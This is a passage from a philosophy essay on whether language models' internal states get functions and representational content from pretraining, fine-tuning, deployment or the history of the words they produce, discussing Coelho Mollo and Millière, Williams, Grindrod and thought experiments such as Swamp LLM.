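### New reasons for keeping an old state

On a selected-effects theory, when post-training builds something new, such as the shortcuts in the letter puzzles, it can get a function from the training that produced it. But most of the states in dispute, including those that correlate with cities and dates, seem to come from pretraining. If they didn't already have the function of tracking the world, fine-tuning would have to give those existing states a new function.

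Biology offers many such cases. Feathers probably evolved before flight and may first have kept dinosaurs warm. In flying birds, selection has since kept wing feathers largely because they help the birds fly. On Peter Godfrey-Smith's modern-history theory of functions (1994), a trait's function depends on the effects that explain why selection has maintained it in the recent past, so a wing feather has the function of helping a bird fly, whatever the first feathers were for. Traits can also lose functions on this theory. If fish have lived in a dark cave for so long that selection no longer maintains their eyes, those eyes no longer have the function of seeing.

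Retaining an existing state can therefore be enough to give it a function. Dretske's animal is a similar case. It already has a brain state that indicates food, and learning to push the door puts that state in control of the pushing. Fine-tuning might likewise take a state that already correlates with the facts and give it more influence over the model's answers. If so, the state should look much the same before and after fine-tuning, as Du and colleagues found for states that correlate with truth, and the similarity isn't evidence against a new function.

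The harder question is whether fine-tuning keeps these states because of the information they carry. In their later post for the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière write that states that help a model produce true answers "persist through this further training" for that reason. But a state can also persist because nothing removes it. Suppose a weight no longer affects the loss, so only weight decay changes it. Each step then multiplies the weight by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. If λ is 0.1 and η is 0.0003, 500,000 steps of pretraining shrink the weight to less than a millionth of its original size. Fine-tuning typically uses fewer and smaller steps. With the same λ and η at 0.00001, 1,000 steps leave the weight at 99.9% of its original size.

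A useless state would tend to disappear during a long pretraining run but could easily survive a short period of fine-tuning, so its survival is weak evidence that anything about fine-tuning preserved it. Similarly, a population of fish would still have eyes after one generation in the dark, even if eyes were useless there.

In preference fine-tuning, the penalty for moving too far from the original model also protects any state that shaped that model's predictions, whether or not the state helps with accuracy. If a state survives for that reason, its survival is still explained by its role in predicting text. A defender of the argument from post-training needs evidence that the preference for true answers also helped the state survive.

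Developers could easily look for such evidence by fine-tuning two copies of a base model on the same pairs of answers, using the raters' real choices for one copy and randomly shuffled choices for the other. If a state that correlates with capital cities ended up equally strong in both copies and influenced their answers equally, its accuracy would not explain why the first copy kept it. If the state gained influence only with the real choices, there would be a good case that training increased its influence because it was accurate, or at least because it matched what raters believe.

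Better tracking after fine-tuning doesn't necessarily show that fine-tuning gave a model the function of tracking. Prakash and colleagues' models got better at keeping track of objects in boxes after fine-tuning on arithmetic, but the arithmetic problems contained no boxes. The attention heads must have been strengthened because of something they did for arithmetic, or as a side effect of other changes. On the modern-history theory, this training could give the heads a function in solving arithmetic problems, but not the function of tracking objects in boxes.

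The theory also needs a definition of "recent" for a model whose training has ended. A sensible rule would give each state the function it got from the last stage that selected for or against it, so states in one model could have functions from different stages. Counting only the final stage would be absurd, because if that stage was reinforcement learning on mathematics, every state in the model would have a mathematical function or none. A state could also have two functions at once if fine-tuning rewarded accuracy while the penalty, or pretraining text mixed into the later stage, continued to select for prediction.

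### Two accidental duplicates

Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss two imaginary cases, much like Davidson's Swampman, in which a model happens to have exactly the same weights as one that went through pretraining and post-training in the normal way. In Swamp LLM, the model is an untrained network whose developers set its weights at random. In Lucky Pre-Training, the model arrives at those weights through pretraining alone.

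Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that Swamp LLM has no grounded states. Its weights have no causal connection with the world, and no selection has given its states functions. It would produce the same sentences as the original, but nothing would make some of its states correct and others mistaken. An ordinary copy of the trained model is different because its weights result from the original's training. The model in Lucky Pre-Training has only the functions that its own pretraining gave it, so whether its states are grounded depends on whether training on prediction alone can give them the function of tracking the world.

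Take a state that correlates with which city is a country's capital. The main positions give these answers about whether it has the function of tracking the real capital:

| View of training | Fully trained model | Lucky Pre-Training | Swamp LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only fine-tuning for accuracy gives such functions | Yes | No | No |
| Prediction gives them only in formal domains, and fine-tuning gives others | Yes | No, though a state for a game board may have one | No |
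| Prediction gives them widely | Yes | Yes | No |
| Neither stage gives them | No | No | No |

Many people find the last column hard to accept. Every experiment on the trained model would have the same result on Swamp LLM. The same probe would read the capital from its activations, and the same intervention would change its answer from "Canberra" to "Sydney". On the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that a good theory of content for neural networks should help us predict what happens when we intervene on a model's states. But if only one of two identical models has a certain content, that content can't help us make these predictions, because both models respond to every intervention in the same way.

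A defender can answer that history is usually an excellent guide to how a system works, and that coincidences like these never happen. In real models, knowing what training selected a state for would help us predict what the state does. That makes history useful as evidence, but it doesn't show that content consists in history. A better answer is that we also use content to explain why a system's states match the world as well as they do. Training explains the match in the trained model, but in Swamp LLM the match is pure luck, and describing its states as working properly would hide this.

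We classify some things by their causes. Skin damage that looks exactly like sunburn isn't sunburn if a chemical caused it. Yet a doctor may treat both injuries the same way, because the present state of the skin determines what will happen next. Critics of teleosemantics think representation should likewise depend on a state's present features, which determine its effects, and not on how the state came about.

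Coelho Mollo and Millière soften the verdict by adding that further training could ground Swamp LLM's states relatively quickly, since even a brief learning history begins to establish functions. But it is unclear how many updates would be enough. In the earlier example of preferring "Canberra" to "Sydney", one update with a learning rate of 1 raised the probability of "Canberra" from 30% to 39%. With a more realistic rate of 0.00001, the same update would raise it by less than a ten-thousandth of a percentage point. If one such update were enough, a change too small to detect in the model's answers would give its states content they had lacked. If many are needed, we should have a reason to draw the line at one number rather than another.

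The natural solution is to let functions come in degrees, as Garson suggests for other reasons. Swamp LLM's states would then gradually acquire functions as training, rather than luck, explained more of their persistence. The first few updates would also affect only the states active on the examples used, so for some time the model would have content in a few places and none elsewhere, even though all its parts worked together exactly as they do in the original.

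Lucky Pre-Training is less far-fetched than it sounds. No base model will match a fine-tuned one exactly, but Du and colleagues' results suggest that for some facts the relevant states are nearly the same in both. Anyone who holds that only fine-tuning gives such states the function of tracking the world has to say that two nearly identical states, in the same layer and with similar effects, differ in whether they are about Canberra. On that view, if both models call Sydney the capital because of the same fault in that state, the fine-tuned model has misrepresented Australia, while the base model may have made no error by its own standard. This version of Grindrod's objection doesn't depend on how large or expensive fine-tuning is.

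The complaint is much weaker against people who think that training on prediction already gives some states the function of tracking the world. They can say that the state was about Canberra all along and that fine-tuning gave it more control over the model's output. They still have to accept the conclusion about Swamp LLM, as does anyone else who thinks that functions depend entirely on past selection.

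## Do a model's functions have to come from its training history?

The odd verdicts about Swamp LLM and Lucky Pre-Training follow from the assumption that only past selection can give a model's states functions. In the conference abstract *Representational Explanation for Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (2026), even Coelho Mollo, who defends a training-based account with Millière, urges philosophers to try developing new theories of representation for neural networks.

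If the functions or content of a model's states can come from something other than its training history, it matters less whether pretraining or fine-tuning produced a state. Philosophers have considered three other sources: people's purposes for a model, the way its internal states match the world, and the history of the words it produces.

### Functions that come from use

Unlike Coelho Mollo's talk, Iwan Williams's talk at the 2026 meeting of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology, *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, offers a new theory (ESPP, 2026). In the abstract, Williams calls functions that come from design, deployment or use "deployment functions". On this theory, a component has the function of doing F if doing F helps the whole system do what people design, deploy or use it to do.

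Suppose a company uses a base model to answer questions about geography. If one of the model's internal states helps it answer correctly by tracking each country's capital, that state has the function of tracking capitals, even though the model was trained only to predict text.

Engineers don't design a network's internal states and usually don't know what they do. The philosopher Hurshman concludes that the parts of an opaque network can't get functions from intentions. Williams replies with the example of ancient Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because some of its minerals form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans didn't know this, but Williams holds that the minerals still had the function of forming the plates, because doing so helped give the Romans what they wanted from the concrete.

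A selected-effects theorist could explain this example too, if Roman builders kept using a recipe because the walls they made with it lasted. The two theories differ on the first wall anyone built with the recipe. If its builder wanted it to withstand the sea, the minerals in that wall have a function straight away on Williams's theory, but on a selected-effects theory they have one only once the wall's success leads someone to repeat the recipe. Most people would probably say that the parts of a working prototype have functions, which favours Williams.

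A deployment function, like a function on Cummins's theory, is a contribution to the activity of a larger system, but people's purposes add a standard that the system can fail to meet. A component is therefore defective if it doesn't make its usual contribution, and a state misrepresents if it should carry information about capitals and doesn't. A state that marks the right capital for nearly every country but marks Sydney for Australia can misrepresent Australia, because it usually contributes by tracking capitals. If no state in the model tracked capitals at all, the company's wishes couldn't give any state that function.

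### What interpretability researchers want to explain

Selected-effects functions also allow for malfunction and misrepresentation, so Williams needs a further reason to prefer deployment functions. Williams finds it in interpretability research, which studies the inner workings of AI models. When researchers say that a state represents something, their aim is to predict when a model will fail, correct its bad behaviour or make it more useful. According to Williams, they mostly want to know how the state contributes to the task people now use the model for, and the state may have played a different role in training.

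This fits the probes and interventions well, since they examine a model as it is now. It also avoids the strangest consequence of the training-based accounts, because if someone deployed Swamp LLM to answer questions, its states would have the same deployment functions as its normally trained twin's.

But researchers sometimes also need to know a state's past role. Suppose fine-tuning strengthened a state because it tracked what raters liked to hear, and a hospital then deploys the model to give accurate medical advice. Given the hospital's purpose, we could call the state a poor tracker of medical facts. Its history is more informative, because it suggests that the advice will be wrong when the truth is unwelcome. Both kinds of function can therefore help researchers predict failures, so the argument from interpretability supports adding deployment functions more than it supports dropping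 functions that come from training.

### Does the content change with the user?

Designers, deployers and users can want different things from the same model. Suppose a base model completes "The capital of Australia is" with "Sydney". This is a failure for a company that uses the model to answer quiz questions, but it may be a success for a sociologist who uses it to estimate which misconceptions are common. A state that tracks what people usually write serves the sociologist directly. It helps the company only where popular opinion is right, because there it also tracks the facts. On Williams's definitions, the same state could therefore have the function of tracking opinion for the sociologist and tracking facts for the company.

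This isn't absurd in itself. A sailor can use a barometer to predict the weather, and a mountaineer can use an identical one to measure altitude. But Ruyant describes a problem for any view on which users alone decide what something represents. If they did, nobody could ever misuse a representation. Yet someone who tries to find their way around Brussels with a map of Lisbon is misusing the map, which is still a map of Lisbon.

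Ruyant's preferred remedy is norms of appropriate use, which can come from makers, institutions or established practice. The proposal concerns whole models as tools for learning about something, but Williams could adopt a similar rule for functions. A company's established service would then count for more than one customer's unusual use of it. The rule would help less with a base model, which developers often release for other people to adapt, with no settled use in mind. Some people use it to answer questions and others use it to compress files. Its states would then have different functions for different people, or no definite function until somebody settled on a use.

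Even without such a rule, users can't give a model's states whatever function they like. If a gambler uses a chatbot to predict next week's lottery numbers, no state inside it acquires the function of tracking those numbers, because no state serves the gambler's purpose by tracking them.

### Is it still the model's own content?

Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether a model's states have intrinsic meaning, that is, meaning that doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation. Deployment functions partly meet this condition. A state can have such a function even if no one interprets the state or knows it exists, but it would have none if nobody had ever wanted anything from the system.

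As Coelho Mollo and Millière understand intrinsic meaning, it can depend on minds. They say that the sentences people utter have intrinsic meaning, although it comes from the speakers' beliefs, desires and intentions. A state inside a chatbot differs because it would get its function from people, not from the chatbot that produces it. Deployment functions therefore make the dependence on people that worried Harnad less direct, but they don't remove it.

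Williams may not mind, since the aim is to make sense of the contents that researchers attribute to AI systems, and people's purposes can explain those contents. But people don't deploy rats' brains as they deploy chatbots, so a state in a rat and a state in a chatbot would represent a location for quite different reasons. In *Representational Explanation for Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Coelho Mollo warns that if AI systems need a fundamentally different theory of representation from brains, the methods that researchers borrow from cognitive science may not suit them.

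Even Williams's collaborators have not settled how far purposes matter. The Pioneer Centre for AI's *Functions and Representations in AI Systems*, a Danish research programme that includes Williams, studies what role users' and designers' intentions play in shaping the functions of components, and how a system's tasks relate to its training objective.

### Matches between a model and the world

In the earlier paper on structural correspondence, Williams started from the idea that some representations work like maps. On a map, the distances between dots match the distances between cities. More generally, a set of internal states corresponds to a set of things in the world if we can pair each state a with a thing f(a) so that relations carry over:

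a stands in relation R to b exactly when f(a) stands in relation S to f(b)

R and S can be different relations. Suppose a model's activity along one direction is 4.2 for Warsaw, 2.7 for Berlin and 0.5 for Paris. Each number is about a fifth of the city's longitude in degrees east, so differences in activity are roughly proportional to differences in longitude.

Such matches are too easy to find to give content by themselves. The same three numbers match the ages of any three people who are 21, 13 and 2. On the accounts Williams draws on, a match gives content only if the system exploits it. This means that later processing is sensitive to the relations among the internal states, and that the system's success at its task depends on how well those relations match the ones in the world. In the standard example, cells in a rat's hippocampus are active in particular places, and cells for neighbouring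 places tend to be active together. On some models of route planning, the rat's brain uses these relations to find the shortest path. If so, a rat will find its way better when the relations among its cells match those among the places more accurately.

There is some evidence that language models meet the first requirement. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick studied how models answer a question about the capital of Poland and found that certain layers add a vector to the activations that changes the likely output from "Poland" to "Warsaw". Adding the same vector while the model processed other countries often moved the output towards the right capital, such as Beijing for China, but had no effect in 37% of cases. Williams takes this as a hint that later layers respond to relations between internal states, but the result doesn't show whether those states match capitals or only the words for them.

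The second requirement is harder for a text-only model to meet. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated the difficulty with a story about two people on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the signals, and eventually replaces one of the correspondents. It may send a sensible reply about coconuts, but Bender and Koller think it doesn't know what any of the messages mean. Williams adapts this worry to structural correspondence. A rat succeeds by reaching places, but a text-only model just takes in and produces text, so it is hard to see how its success could depend on anything besides text.

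Williams responds that a text-only model's success can still depend on the facts if its task is to answer questions and not just to produce likely words. Williams follows Shea in identifying a model's task by the outcomes that its training stabilised. A base model's only task is then to predict text, but its states could still represent the world if their correspondence to real places helped it predict words.

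An experiment by Chen and colleagues comes close to testing this. They trained probes to read the latitude and longitude of cities from the activations of two models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo, neither of which had been fine-tuned on human feedback. When they moved the activations away from a city's true coordinates, the models became much worse at naming the country it was in. Moving them closer helped only slightly. Williams objects that Chen and colleagues scored the answers by their truth, though the models' task was to give probable continuations, and that they didn't test whether a match with patterns in text would have mattered more.

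Deployment functions would change the first of these criticisms. In the 2025 paper, Williams used training history to decide what counts as success, an approach dropped in the 2026 abstract. Chen and colleagues were using the models to answer questions about geography, so if use is enough to give a system a task, truth was the right measure after all. But then the experimenters helped create the function they were looking for, and another team could have created a different one by scoring the same answers on how common they were. The structural account is more informative about a base model if something other than the experiment determines its task.

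### Words with functions of their own

Grindrod denies that pretraining gives a model's internal states world-involving functions, and thinks we should look instead at the words the model produces. Grindrod relies mainly on Millikan's theory of language, which applies the idea of selection to words and grammatical forms.

On this theory, words survive partly because they are useful to both speakers and hearers. Speakers say "It is raining" to get hearers to believe that it is, and hearers benefit from believing it if speakers are usually right. Millikan calls an effect that keeps both sides using an expression in this way the expression's stabilizing function. Statements have the function of producing true beliefs, and commands that of getting people to comply. The sounds used for each function are largely a matter of convention.

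An expression keeps its function even when it fails to perform it. A lie still has the function of producing a true belief, because the history of its expressions determines their function, not what the speaker wants. Millikan gets from function to meaning by adding that a sentence, like a bee's dance, performs its function by corresponding to a state of affairs. "It is raining in Warsaw" does so by corresponding to the weather in Warsaw, so it is true if it is raining there and false if it isn't.

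On this account, a new use of a word must belong to the same line of reproduction as earlier uses, but no particular mental state has to accompany it. If an ant crawling over sand happens to trace the shape of an English sentence, the function of those words doesn't help explain why the shape appeared. A language model, by contrast, produces the word "rain" because it has learned from a vast record of people using the word for their own purposes. Grindrod concludes that the word's function helps explain why the model produces it, and therefore that the model's "rain" means what ours does.

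Grindrod doesn't extend this to every machine that outputs words. Grindrod argues that a bigram model, which chooses each word based only on the one before it, analyses language too superficially to capture why people use a word, whereas a large language model's analysis goes deep enough. This distinction is doubtful. A bigram model may produce "rain" after "heavy" because people often wrote "heavy rain", and they wrote it because the phrase served its purpose. The function of "rain" is therefore part of the bigram model's history too. It would be simpler to say that both models inherit the meanings of words, and that the larger one is far better at using them.

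The distinction also fits poorly with Grindrod's scepticism about internal states. One reason people write "Canberra" after "the capital of Australia is" is that Canberra is the capital. If a model is sensitive to the reasons people use words, some of its states may well be sensitive to such facts. Grindrod can reply that being sensitive to a fact doesn't give a state the function of tracking it. That reply is consistent, but it doesn't settle whether any internal states have that function.

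Grindrod reaches a similar conclusion from Gareth Evans's account of names. Evans distinguished producers, who have met the named thing and so can add to a community's information about it, from consumers, who only draw on that information. We are all consumers of the name "Aristotle", and we still use it to refer to him. Grindrod thinks a language model is a consumer of every name it uses. Evans also required speakers to intend to take part in the practice of using a name, but Grindrod drops this condition.

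On either version, pretraining is enough to make a model's words meaningful. A base model that writes "The capital of Australia is Sydney" has written something false about Australia, whether or not any state inside it has the function of tracking capitals. Coelho Mollo and Millière instead expect a model's outputs to get their meaning from its internal states. If Grindrod is right, a base model's meaningful sentences are no evidence that its internal states are about the world.

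### Reference by design

*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* also holds that a model's outputs have meaning, but bases that meaning on what its designers intended. Its main example is a bank that sends automatic e-mails to a father and son, both named Samuel, who share an e-mail account. Each message refers to only one of them, although nobody at the bank was thinking of either when the computer sent it. The general intentions of the bank, its programmers and its customers are enough to make it refer to him. In the same way, a thermostat that displays the temperature states a truth because its makers designed it to. ChatGPT's designers meant it to produce true and relevant sentences, and where they succeeded, the names in those sentences refer.

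The essay rejects Steffen Koch's proposal that language models borrow the reference of names from the people who wrote their training text, as someone can refer to Einstein after overhearing his name. It argues that training uses this text only as data about word sequences, much as a researcher might count how often "and" occurs in philosophy books. The comparison is weak because counting "and" doesn't depend on what the books are about, while the essay itself holds that a model's calculations implicitly contain a conception of the world. The essay also relies partly on ChatGPT's answers about how it works. These add little evidence because, by ChatGPT's own account, they repeat public documentation and don't come from inspecting its internal states.

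Like Williams's Roman builders, the designers in this account need only a general intention about the whole system. They don't have to think about Canberra for the model's use of "Canberra" to refer to it. But it is less certain that a base model's names refer. They do if its developers wanted it to write true sentences. If the developers wanted only a good starting point for fine-tuning, it isn't clear that design gives the names any reference. On Grindrod's view, the history of the words would give them reference in either case.

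The essay and Williams's abstract also differ on accidental models. According to the essay, an accidental duplicate of a language model, with no designers and no training on human text, would not be stating truths. On Williams's account, the duplicate would acquire functions once somebody deployed it. Williams's view seems closer to how we treat simpler instruments. If lightning assembled a working thermostat and someone hung it on a wall to read the temperature, we would soon describe its readings as right or two degrees off.
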